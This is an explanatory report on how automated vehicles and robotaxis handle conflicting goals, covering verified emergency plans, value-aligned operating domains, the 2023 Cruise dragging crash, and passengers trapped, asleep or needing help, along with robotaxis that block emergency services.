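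In some runs, however, the tuned policy made the ship turn for home after it had sighted the sailor. Most people would find that appalling, even if they accept that a search must end at some point. Jones and colleagues therefore tried a policy under which the ship abandons the search if fuel runs low and it has found nobody, but always completes the rescue once it has sighted the sailor. This policy achieved almost the same combination of rescues and returns as the tuned one. The requirement to complete the rescue probably makes so little difference because a ship that has found the sailor has already done most of the searching.

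A single weight on "rescue" can't represent this preference, because the preference depends on the facts. The ship is justified in making a limited search for a missing sailor, but once the sailor is in view, it must attempt the rescue even if that uses more fuel.

In the other scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once. Each attack lasts up to 30 minutes and succeeds 95 per cent of the time if nobody intervenes. The naval ship can reach and protect only one of the four. Its standing orders make protecting each of them the same duty, so ranking duties doesn't settle which one to protect. A rulebook would have the same problem unless the score inside the rule differed between attacks.

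Jones and colleagues compared three ways for a naval ship to choose which vessel to help: go to the nearest attack, protect the vessel with the highest likely ransom, or multiply each ransom by how much help would improve that vessel's chances. Suppose the ransoms for two vessels are 10 and 4, and help would improve their chances by 20 and 90 percentage points. The expected savings are 2 and 3.6, so the naval ship should go to the vessel with the lower ransom. This third method gave the best results over 1,000 runs, but the researchers judged all three by the ransom avoided, which favoured the third because that is what it maximises. The result shows which facts the program needs, but not whether ransom is the right thing to count.

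In a variation that tested the effect of new information, naval command sent a memo saying that merchant ships of all sizes were now getting water cannons, and two of the four ships under attack could use them. A program that ignored the memo sometimes protected ships that could have defended themselves and left others exposed. Jones and colleagues add that the program should consider who sent such information, since a random social media post making the same claim would deserve less trust.

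They also describe a case without simulation results. Pirates threaten a merchant ship while an unidentified object drifts nearby, and the naval ship doesn't have time to deal with both. It sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, then goes after the pirates. The software finds an action that removes the conflict, so it no longer needs to rank the two tasks.

Several of these lessons apply to road vehicles. A vehicle's duties to an injured person should depend on whether it has detected or hit someone, and they should continue even if its camera loses sight of that person. It should give more weight to a message from the fleet company about a closed road than to a stranger's shout. Like the drone, a robotaxi can also avoid choosing between two tasks by calling an ambulance while it keeps driving.

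The numbers and timescale in the pirate example don't apply to cars. A pirate attack lasts up to half an hour, whereas a car may have a few seconds. Jones and colleagues assumed that the program already had the relevant knowledge and did not measure how long it would take to find, though they acknowledge that evaluating the facts carefully conflicts with the need to respond quickly. They also relied on their own sense of what people would expect, without asking anyone. Ransom has no equivalent on the road. Two injured pedestrians can't be compared by price, and the European rule against weighting people by personal characteristics would forbid many of the other obvious ways to compare them in an unavoidable crash.

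### An emergency plan that a computer can check

When the vehicle has no time for this kind of search, it needs responses programmers have written in advance. One established way to write them is as a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are statements the program currently treats as true, such as "there is ice ahead". Its desires are the states it should bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to carry out. All three are data, and their names don't imply that the program has a mind.

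Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote a simulated taxi of this kind in a programming language called Gwendolen. One of its emergency plans reads:

```
+!liability_controller [achieve]
   {B unavoidable_obstacles, ~B human_controller_ready}
   <- sound_alarm, brakes;
```

The first line is the trigger, the event that makes the program consider this plan. Here it is the goal of deciding who should control the car. The guard, in braces, lists the conditions for using the plan. B stands for "believes" and ~ for "not", so the plan applies when the program believes it can't avoid an obstacle and does not believe a human is ready to drive. The body, after the arrow, tells the car to sound an alarm and brake.

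The other plans have the same trigger but different guards. If the obstacle is unavoidable and a human is ready, the car hands over control. In a harsh environment, such as an icy road, it also hands over to a ready human, but if nobody is ready it sounds the alarm, slows down and keeps driving. If it can get round the obstacle, it keeps control. When ice and an unavoidable obstacle occur together, the program uses the obstacle plan because it comes earlier in the code. When the car forms a new belief, it can therefore replace the goal of finishing the journey with the goal of stopping or handing over.

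Alves and colleagues chose braking as the fallback so that the car would not have to solve a trolley problem itself. Braking is easier to defend than handing control to the driver. Millan Blanquel (2021) points out in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* that a driver may not have time to regain control, understand the situation and react. Even a driver who was ready to take over a minute earlier may be unable to help half a second before a crash.

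Because the plans are short and explicit, another program can check them. Simulating 1,000 trips might miss a rare combination of events, but a model checker examines every sequence of events that its model allows. Alves and colleagues used one called AJPF to check four properties of the taxi. One of them, in simplified notation, is:

always: (B unavoidable obstacle and not B human ready) → brakes

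If the check succeeds, the program will always choose braking when it has the belief about the obstacle but not the belief about the human. Such a guarantee would be hard to get for a large learned model, which has no readable plans to inspect.

The guarantee depends on the program's beliefs, though, and these may be false. If the cameras miss a fallen tree, the program has no belief that there is an obstacle. The condition in the property is then false, so the property still holds while the car drives into the tree. To prove that the car brakes for every real tree, the model would have to include the sensors and everything that could confuse them, and nobody can list all of that for a public road.

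The effect of a missing belief also depends on how the programmer writes the guard. If the program has no information about the human, it treats her as unready and the car brakes, which is cautious. But if it has no information about the obstacle, the car continues. The programmer could reverse this default so that the car continues only if it believes the road is clear, but the car would then make more unnecessary stops.

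Time is another limit. The property about handing over control requires only that the program "eventually" adopt the goal of letting a ready human drive, so a handover an hour later would satisfy it. The taxi's world is also a small grid of squares where "brakes" is just the name of an action, so the proof doesn't show that a real car would stop before it reached the obstacle.

### When the vehicle has to ask

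The simulated taxi hands over control in two situations that its programmers listed. A manufacturer needs a more general way to state which conflicts a vehicle may settle alone. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) proposes the value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) for this purpose. A VODD extends the ordinary ODD by specifying which goals the vehicle may trade off against each other and when someone else must decide.

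In their example, a car on a motorway has three goals: reduce emissions, keep the journey short and help traffic flow smoothly. The VODD leaves these unranked, so the car can trade one against another as the situation changes, for example by slowing down to save energy or to let a truck merge. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account by the same researchers, explains that a fixed order would be a mistake because punctuality may matter more than energy on the way to an important meeting but less on a leisure trip.

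The car may enter this VODD only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. It may stay only while it is on the motorway in normal traffic, has no plan to leave the motorway within 30 seconds and is still heading for the agreed destination. The gap between 60 and 30 seconds helps prevent the car from entering the VODD and leaving it almost at once.

The car involves the driver under two further conditions. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20 per cent longer than necessary, so if the trip should take 100 minutes, the limit is 120. If the car predicts with 80 per cent confidence that it will exceed the limit, it keeps making its own trade-offs, but at 85 per cent it asks the driver what to do. The car also transfers control if it predicts with 70 per cent confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds. The lower threshold is reasonable because a needless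 handover is a nuisance, whereas a late one could leave the driver no time to prepare for the slip road.

When the car prompts the driver about the delay, it keeps driving, and the driver only has to decide which goal takes priority. A design that handed over control at every conflict would make people steer even when a decision about priorities was enough.

Asking a person for a decision is useful only if the answer can arrive in time. Rakow and colleagues therefore include a component that estimates the last feasible moment for an answer and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. The system must also explain the conflict in terms the person can understand. For example, a driver who has been watching a film needs to hear that the vehicle will arrive late because it is saving energy, without a list of all the sensor data.

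VODDs are a proposed design, and no one has reported a road trial of one. The figure of 85 per cent is useful only if the car's predictions come true about as often as it estimates. Designers would also have to define "normal traffic" precisely enough for software to recognise it. Rakow and colleagues leave open what it means to uphold a value over time. They suggest a designer might require a car to favour the environment over efficiency for more than half the distance travelled, but a car could satisfy that rule and still make poor choices in the situations that mattered most.

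The motorway example also assumes that the driver can answer the car, but in a medical emergency the driver may be the patient.

### A passenger collapses

In this invented example, a robotaxi is taking a woman to the airport along a motorway at 90 km/h (25 metres per second). She is alone in the car when she slumps sideways and stops moving.

A cabin camera can detect that a passenger's posture has changed, and a microphone can detect that she has gone quiet, but she may just have fallen asleep. The least disruptive way to learn more is for the vehicle to ask her loudly whether she is all right and offer a button to press. If she was asleep, this only wakes her. If she doesn't respond, she may be ill, deaf or wearing headphones, and the vehicle has reason to ask someone else.

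If a passenger has a medical emergency, a remote employee could look at the camera image, speak to her and call the emergency services. A companion in the car might know about an existing illness. The emergency dispatcher probably knows where the nearest free ambulance is and which hospital can take her, while the car can estimate how long it would take to reach each hospital. Neither has all the information needed for the decision, so the remote employee should connect them at once, which doesn't require the car to stop.

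The car can wait for an answer only until it has to prepare to exit. Suppose the exit for the nearest hospital is 2,000 metres ahead. At 25 metres per second, the car will reach it in 80 seconds. If it needs 20 seconds to change lanes and slow down, an answer must arrive within 60 seconds. The car might allow 10 seconds for the passenger to respond, which leaves 50 seconds for the employee and the dispatcher. They should treat this as a maximum, because the passenger's condition may not allow any delay, and the car can't assess that. Meanwhile, the car can move into the lane nearest the exit without committing to take it.

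The choice among hospital, roadside stop and ambulance depends mainly on when someone can start to treat her.

| Option | When treatment can start | When it is the better choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a hospital | On arrival, once staff reach the car | The hospital is close and the ambulance is far away | Nobody looks after her on the way; the car stops at the wrong entrance |
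| Stop at the roadside and wait for an ambulance | When the crew arrives, or earlier if someone nearby can help | A crew is close, or a companion needs the car to be still | Passing traffic endangers her and the crew; a queue delays the ambulance |
| Meet the ambulance at an agreed place | When the two vehicles meet | The ambulance is coming from the direction in which the car is heading | The meeting place is hard to find, or one vehicle waits for the other |

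A simple rule is to drive to the hospital when that would take less time than an ambulance would need to reach the roadside. The rule is too simple when the two times are close, because the ambulance crew can treat the passenger where she is, whereas a robotaxi that arrives at a hospital may sit outside until someone notices it. The car can estimate the driving time fairly well but has to get the ambulance's arrival time from the dispatcher. Stopping without an ambulance on the way would leave her no better off than continuing to the airport, unless somebody nearby can help.

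If nobody answers within the 60 seconds, the car should take the exit. Driving past it could put the hospital out of reach until the next junction, which is a case of causal preclusion. Leaving the motorway keeps all three options open, because the car can then continue to the hospital or wait for an ambulance somewhere safer than the hard shoulder. The next deadline is the point where the road to the hospital branches off, and the car can keep asking until then.

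In Rakow and colleagues' terms, the designers would add an exit condition for an unresponsive passenger and name the remote employee as the person who decides. The destination and the person in charge of it change, but the car still obeys traffic law on the way to the hospital, as the European regulation requires.

The software also keeps monitoring the passenger after it changes the destination. If she wakes up and says that she only wanted to sleep, there is no longer a reason to go to the emergency department, but software that had stopped checking would take her there anyway.

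### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

When a vehicle changes its goal by mistake, the result can be worse than a wasted trip. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

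The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her at about 35 km/h (21.7 mph) and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The empty robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 30 km/h (18.6 mph). Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

Cruise's software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person and keep the car where it was. After a less serious collision, it was supposed to move the car to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. The software located the point of impact from its record of where nearby objects had been just before the collision. At that moment the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

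The car's software made a second mistake. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, so even the milder response did not require it to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, and the software rejected the position as a place to stop.

The car set off again 1.83 seconds after the impact, one-twentieth of a second after it had stopped. It dragged the woman about 6 metres (20 feet) and reached 12 km/h (7.7 mph). A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not identify or track them. Her body resisted the motion and one wheel turned differently from the others, so the software registered a fault in the car's own movement and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres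 (100 feet).

The main problem was the car's error about the woman's location, rather than its priorities. The software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a person, so it did not need to recognise her to choose the right response. It had a suitable rule for a person in front of the car, but the location error led it to apply a different one. Koopman notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which means that the components worked as designed. A model checker could have proved that the car always stays still when it registers a head-on collision with a person. That proof would have remained valid throughout the dragging, because the car had not registered the collision as head-on.

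In terms of the five steps, the software detected the collision but diagnosed it wrongly, and it did not gather more facts before choosing a new goal. Its cameras had recorded the Nissan hitting a pedestrian a few metres away, and it had then lost track of her, which should have raised doubt about the diagnosis. After the car moved off, the software monitored the wheels but did not check for the person the car had hit. The car stopped only because her body affected the wheels.

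Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the woman, but that an alert one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, because Exponent itself calculated that this was the last chance to brake. He also warns that the published reports probably show Cruise in the most favourable light possible. Exponent and Koopman agree about the car's second movement, which is the part of the incident that concerns the change of goal.

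Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly after a collision and not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath it. He argues that the Cruise car should also have needed approval from remote staff before moving. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. The comparison with the motorway exit supports his case for waiting. The collapsed passenger's car loses the chance to take the exit if it waits too long, but the Cruise car was stationary in a city street and had no deadline. Waiting would have blocked a lane, while moving on a wrong diagnosis could injure someone and could not be undone.

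The rule would need exceptions, such as when the car had stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire. Remote staff could also make mistakes. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Yet Cruise first classed the crash as minor because the staff had described it as a "minor collision". A pause would have given them a chance to keep the car still, but they would have had to understand what they were seeing.

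Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, recorded the defect as software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was, particularly if it had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

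## When should a passenger's instruction change what the vehicle does?

The Cruise car was empty when it drove off with a woman underneath it. A passenger might have felt the impact and wanted the car to stay where it was, but today's robotaxis give passengers little control over how the car moves. A rider can ask for a stop, but the car chooses where, and nobody on board can make a stationary car drive away. Being unable to drive away has caused more trouble, because people outside have learned that they can trap a robotaxi and its passengers by standing in front of it.

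### What passengers can ask for

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lets riders change their destination or add stops in its app at any time. Calling 911 from the app also sends an urgent alert to support staff, according to a company statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Waymo's help page *In-car features* describes a "Pull over" button in the app and on the car's screen, and a Support button that connects riders to an employee. Riders may use the screens, seats and windows but no other controls, so they may not get behind the wheel.

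Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* says riders can edit the destination in the app and touch "Pull Over" or "Support" on the screen. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* advises riders to stay inside after an unexpected stop unless told otherwise, and to call 911 in an emergency.

Zoox's vehicles have a touchscreen beside each seat and an emergency call button above each row, according to the company's *Rider Manual*. The button is easy to press by mistake. The accessibility company Evinced describes how a blind rider set it off while reading its Braille label. An accidental call does little harm, but an accidental emergency stop on a motorway could cause a crash, so a control that stops the car at once needs some protection against accidental presses.

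Opening a door is different because it exposes the passenger to whatever is outside. Amazon says that at the end of a Zoox ride, the screen prompts riders to open the doors. For emergencies, there is a release handle behind glass, and a recorded Zoox message tells people to break the glass, then pull the handle and the door together. Waymo discourages riders from getting out during an attack. *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024) reports that the company advises riders to stay inside until a staff member arrives, unless they urgently need to leave. This caution has some basis, since Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* mentions women who stepped out of a Waymo while men were jumping on and off it and then could not get back in.

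### From the request to the stop

When a passenger taps "Pull over" in a Waymo, the car looks for a safe place to stop unless the passenger cancels the request, and support staff may call to check on them, according to the company's help page. In the meantime the car keeps driving. At 50 km/h, it would need about 24 seconds to reach a safe space 300 metres ahead, but could brake to a halt in its own lane in about 5 seconds. Waiting for the safe space makes sense if the passenger feels sick, but the extra 19 seconds could be disastrous if the cabin is on fire.

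When Tesla began carrying riders in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, its cars had separate "pull over" and "stop in lane" buttons, according to Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*. *Tesla Robotaxi roundup*, an EVWire newsletter, lists early incidents involving each button. On one ride, the employee pressed "stop in lane" because the car did not seem to detect a delivery driver who had stopped suddenly and begun to reverse. On another, a passenger pressed "pull over" and the car stopped behind traffic without quite clearing a junction.

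Sometimes the car does not stop when people want it to. In December 2024, a Waymo carrying Mike Johns drove in circles around a car park. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Los Angeles man trapped in circling Waymo says he missed his flight* (2025), a support agent told him she would try to pull the car over but seemed to struggle. Waymo said the delay lasted about five minutes.

In May 2026, Elliot Slade's Waymo drove through the cones around a construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco and sped up. Slade recalls in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that a highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". He could see the signs, lights and cones, so he knew the car was in the wrong place, but he would have found it much harder to judge where in the zone it could safely stop.

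That is a good reason to let the passenger decide whether the trip ends and the vehicle decide where. This arrangement fails if the software is already malfunctioning, since it may also mishandle the passenger's request. Designers could add a second control that, when held down for a few seconds, makes the car brake in its lane. To help someone in Johns's position, this control would have to operate the brakes without going through the planning software.

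### Six minutes in a blocked car

In January 2026, a Waymo was taking Doug Fulop and two other passengers home through San Francisco when a man who had walked across the road ahead of the car turned back and started screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot, according to Griffith's New York Times report *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, reprinted in The Star (2026). The car stayed where it was because a person was close to it. Fulop thought it was unsafe to run because the man was also trying to open the locked doors.

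The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Support staff said that Waymo would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. The software does not let riders take over the driving. The attack lasted about six minutes. By the end, bystanders were cheering the man on, which distracted him, and once he moved far enough from the car, it drove away. Police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account.

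A Waymo spokesperson told Griffith that support staff had stayed on the phone with the riders and that such an attack was a "rare occurrence". Fulop stopped using the service for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless Waymo changed its policy of not intervening.

A milder case from September 2024 had already drawn attention to the problem. A man stood in front of a Waymo at a red light on Mission Street in San Francisco, left, and came back with a second man. They demanded the phone number of Amina Green, who was riding alone. She told the public broadcaster KQED that the encounter lasted a few minutes and that the car's screen displayed a message that help would come shortly. After the men moved away, the car did not start driving until she pressed the support button. Waymo could fix that delay without deciding how the car should respond to attackers, because nobody was in the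 way by then.

Green still felt safer in a Waymo than with ride-hailing drivers, some of whom had made her uncomfortable. In May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told Griffith that he had felt safe inside because the car's cameras were recording the men and because a human driver might have panicked, made things worse or made him hand over his wallet.

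Locked doors gave Sherman Watson less protection when two men stopped his Waymo at a traffic light in San Francisco's Marina District on 9 May 2026. According to *Incident 1599* (2026), the AI Incident Database's summary of a San Francisco Chronicle report, one man grabbed the bumper, then both smashed the windows and climbed on the car. Watson asked support staff to move the car, but they declined. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he was in the front passenger seat as the windscreen shattered and could not sound the horn during the ordeal, which lasted about ten minutes. He reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life.

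These cases reached the press because they were frightening, so they are weak evidence of how often passengers face attacks. Waymo provided about 15 million trips in 2025, and it calls such incidents rare in its public replies but gives no count. In late 2024, Gazetteer SF found no report of a robbery or of a violent assault on a robotaxi passenger. Waymo's advice to stay inside has probably worked most of the time, but it depends on the windows holding, which they did not in Watson's case.

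### Should a passenger be able to order an escape?

One argument for giving passengers more power is that they can see and hear threats that the vehicle's software doesn't recognize. The software treats a man near the bumper as a pedestrian and waits, but the passenger can hear that he is threatening to kill someone. A taxi driver in the same position would drive away. Would-be attackers know this, which probably prevents some attacks, but they have no reason to expect a robotaxi to leave.

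*Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, describes laughing cyclists who held up a Waymo by weaving in front of it with a reporter on board. The Post also interviewed four passengers who had experienced harassment or felt threatened. All four described their rides as generally positive but wanted Waymo to respond better to threats. One wished someone could have "slammed on the gas", and another wanted more control over the route. Reporters found these passengers because something had gone wrong, so the interviews can't show how many riders want an override, but they do show what kinds of control frightened riders wish for.

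But better information probably would not have freed the blocked cars. When Green called support, the operator had already seen the men through the car's cameras. In Fulop's case, support's stated reason for not moving the car was that someone was standing nearby, and they would presumably have said the same if they had believed everything he told them. So the dispute is mainly about what a car may do once everyone agrees that an attack is under way.

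Letting the car push forward could hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A crowd had formed by the end of the attack on Fulop's car, and a car that edged through it could have knocked over a bystander or run over someone's foot. Even the attacker may not deserve to be hit by a two-tonne car. A man who bangs on a window might be threatening the passengers, or he might be warning them that smoke is coming from under the car.

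Passengers can also be drunk, or dangerous themselves. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Waymo called the police in September 2026 after noticing two riders handling an assault rifle in one of its cars. The gun was loaded, and police arrested the riders, who were juveniles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun*. If the car had been designed to drive at people whenever a passenger claimed to be in danger, those riders could have used it as a second weapon. How much evidence the vehicle needs before acting on such a claim depends on how often these claims are true and how much harm a false one could do.

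A driver who hits an attacker to escape makes the decision, carries it out and is responsible for the result. In a robotaxi, the passenger would make the decision and the software would carry it out, and it is far from clear who would be responsible. Koopman told the Post that passengers cannot command a vehicle to break the rules of the road, for instance by driving at someone in self-defence. He told Gazetteer SF that a human driver is "the captain of the ship", a role that a computer that can only navigate traffic does not fill.

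The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* asks whether the legal standards for human self-defence can reasonably apply to a machine, and argues that society should set the rule instead of leaving it to companies. The European Union has already set part of that rule by banning putting passengers' lives first. A car designed to drive at an attacker when a passenger tells it to would be hard to reconcile with that ban.

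The objections to driving at people are convincing, and a passenger's word alone should not be enough to permit it. But they are much weaker reasons for a car to stay still, because it can often move without moving towards anyone. Waymo's refusal to direct a car away whenever someone is nearby seems to rule out such movement too.

### Leaving without driving at anyone

Reversing is one possibility. With sensors facing both forwards and backwards, a robotaxi can check for people and cars behind it better than a frightened human driver could. Zoox's vehicles can travel in either direction without turning around, and EVWire reports that a Tesla robotaxi in Austin backed out when a delivery van blocked its way.

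Reversing might have worked for Green, whose harassers stood in front of the car, if no other vehicle had pulled up behind her. It could not have helped Sorman-Nilsson, who had men all around him, and would have been risky for Watson, because the car could have dragged the man holding its bumper. A car reversing at 5 km/h, slow enough to stop almost immediately for a child, takes about seven seconds to cover 10 metres, so an attacker on foot can keep up. Reversing therefore helps only if the car can soon turn or drive away faster.

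Rerouting early avoids a confrontation and suits threats that build up slowly. One Saturday night in November 2024, a car full of young men followed two sisters riding home in a Waymo, honking and shouting at them. Stephanie, the sister who told the Post about it, could not follow the older rules of thumb for drivers, such as not leading a pursuer home, because she did not know how to change the car's route. A 911 dispatcher told her that police could not go to a moving vehicle. The pursuers gave up a minute from her house.

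Waymo's app would have let Stephanie choose a new destination, although neither she nor the support staff could have chosen the streets the car took. Waymo could make this easier with a single button that sends the car to the nearest staffed police station or other busy, well-lit place. The police would then know where to meet it. The car can obey such a request at once and without proof, because other road users don't have to do anything and a mistaken passenger loses only a few minutes.

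Avoiding trouble on a larger scale creates problems for other people. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short* reports that Waymo once ended a couple's ride early because its operations team had learned of a planned protest. The company refunded the fare, but the couple had to walk back to the hotel, and the wife has difficulty walking long distances. Green suggested to KQED that the cars avoid certain districts where many people are out in the street. That would protect riders passing through but make it harder for people who live there to get a taxi.

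Another idea is to let the car make an unusual manoeuvre once a remote employee has confirmed the threat. The main objection is that this could take too long. In October 2024, a man with a knife knocked on the window of a Waymo at a red light and walked away before the rider could call anyone. Koopman doubts that ordinary customer service workers could help in such cases, because they would take too long to work out what was happening. He suggests that a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car may be better, though the industry has yet to settle who would be responsible for their actions. The team would also need a form of remote control that, according to Koopman, Waymo says its staff do not have.

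The objection about time is much weaker for longer attacks. Fulop had six minutes and Watson about ten, which is long enough for a trained person to look at the camera images, warn the people outside and wait for a gap. But confirmation helps only if the company has decided what the car may do next. A workable rule might allow the car, after confirmation, to reverse or cross a solid line as soon as it has a path with nobody in it, but still forbid it to push through people. In Fulop's case, such a rule could have let the car drive away whenever the man stepped back from one side, instead of leaving the timing to the crowd.

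The lowest-risk measures do not require the vehicle to move. Watson wanted to sound the horn. A 2024 Waymo help page told threatened riders that the car might stay put until police arrived and might address bystanders through an external speaker. A loud warning that cameras are recording and police are on their way would put nobody at risk, even if the passenger had misjudged the situation. It might also have deterred Watson's attackers, though men willing to smash a windscreen might have ignored it.

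### Passengers who cannot give instructions

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride home in Los Angeles and woke nearly an hour after the trip had ended to find firefighters opening the door. A remote employee had tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers and then called 911, according to *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, a report by Bloomberg journalists in the Los Angeles Times.

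Emergency crews in Austin call such cases "sleepers". The city recorded 99 in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 in 2025, though San Francisco has not released a figure. Robotaxi companies don't publish their own counts, so outsiders can't work out how often this happens per trip.

Taxi drivers wake sleeping passengers by shouting or shaking them. Remote staff can speak through the car and look at the cabin cameras, but an unconscious passenger may look the same as a sleeping one. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911. Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack when the employee can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Only about 3 per cent of these calls lead to a hospital trip, which would be about three of the 99.

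Those three are the reason for assuming the worst. At 3 per cent, crews attend about 32 people who can stay out of hospital for each one who cannot. Sending a crew is still worthwhile if missing a real emergency would be more than 32 times as bad as making one unnecessary journey, as it clearly would be for someone whose heart has stopped. The case is weaker when the last free ambulance crew is sent and another patient needs it. Roger Patterson, a commander with the area's emergency medical service, told the city council in April 2026 that the calls were "very resource-heavy" and that most of these passengers needed no further treatment.

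If a cabin sensor could reliably detect breathing, dispatchers would no longer have to treat every silent passenger as a possible heart attack. This would reduce unnecessary emergency callouts while still getting help to passengers in danger. The company could send an employee to wake a passenger who was clearly breathing and had no other sign of illness, and call an ambulance if that failed. The employee would take longer to arrive than a fire engine, and a breathing passenger may still have had a stroke or an overdose, so the company would need medical advice on when to send an employee instead of an emergency crew.

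In December 2025, a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo, as a passenger in Phoenix had before her. The vehicle detected "unusual activity", and a remote employee called to check on her and then contacted 911. Support staff needed to get medical help to her and, ideally, tell her whether to keep going or stop and wait for the ambulance. They did not need to override anything, because she had already chosen the right destination and could speak for herself.

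David Margines of Waymo argues that the company's cars can be safer than a taxi in an emergency, because a taxi driver may not know how to respond. He has a point about calling for help, since Waymo has specialised staff who coordinate with first responders. But a taxi driver can hold a pressure bandage or pull an unconscious passenger upright, while remote staff have to rely on the local fire service for physical help.

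Cities pay for much of this help. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that companies lose much of their incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it, and that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. A fee for each unnecessary call would correct the incentive, but it would give remote staff a reason to hesitate to call for help when a passenger might be dying. Charging companies by the number of trips would recover the money without adding a fee to each call, though it would do less to encourage better breathing sensors.

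## How should a vehicle respond when police or rescuers need it to move?

A robotaxi can delay emergency crews by blocking their way, even with nobody on board. Stopping, the usual fallback, protects the car from a crash but doesn't help a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it.

### How a safe stop endangers other people

Suppose a robotaxi comes to a street full of emergency vehicles. Driving slowly to the next side street carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a minor collision, and stopping carries none. If one stop in 50 delays an ambulance, stopping is 200 times as likely to do harm as moving. Stopping is the better choice only if a minor collision is more than 200 times as bad as a delayed ambulance. These numbers are invented, but a real car can estimate its own collision risk from its sensors, while it has little evidence about who urgently needs the road.

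A stopped car also creates ordinary traffic hazards. Tandon and colleagues describe several robotaxis in Austin that pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Other drivers could not see as far ahead and had less time to notice hazards.

Tandon and colleagues list eleven cases from public sources. Five come from a single California State Assembly hearing in April 2024, four from news reports and two from documents by San Francisco officials. They attribute each case to a failure of perception, planning or control, or to two of these. They cite control in seven cases, planning in six and perception in five.

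Those counts are weak evidence of which part of the software most needs work. The researchers inferred the causes from outside accounts, and they use "control" loosely, to cover both a fault in carrying out a planned movement and an incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. One of the eleven vehicles was a food-delivery robot, and some entries describe a recurring complaint instead of a single event. Public reports can't provide the representative sample that Tandon and colleagues say they aimed for, because they over-represent dramatic events and there is no central reporting system to compare them with. The list is useful as a catalogue of ways in which stopping can go wrong.

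### The blocked ambulance in Austin

At 1:58 am on 1 March 2026, Austin's dispatchers received the first call about a shooting in the city's nightlife district. Three victims and the gunman died, and 15 other people were injured. Roger Patterson of the local ambulance service told a council meeting that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after that call and blocked an ambulance, The Austin Chronicle reported.

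According to Waymo's explanation in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, a rider had hailed the car after the shooting. Near the pickup point, the car detected that the road was blocked and began a U-turn, then yielded when another ambulance appeared. If this is right, the car recognised the ambulance and gave way by stopping. Stopping works when a car is at the side of the road, but this one was halfway through its turn and sideways across the street. Tandon and colleagues blame both perception and planning, whereas Waymo's account suggests a fault mainly in planning.

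A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists, switched off the automated driving system and drove the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that he did this within a minute and a half of arriving. The ambulance took another route, and city officials said the delay did not significantly affect patient care.

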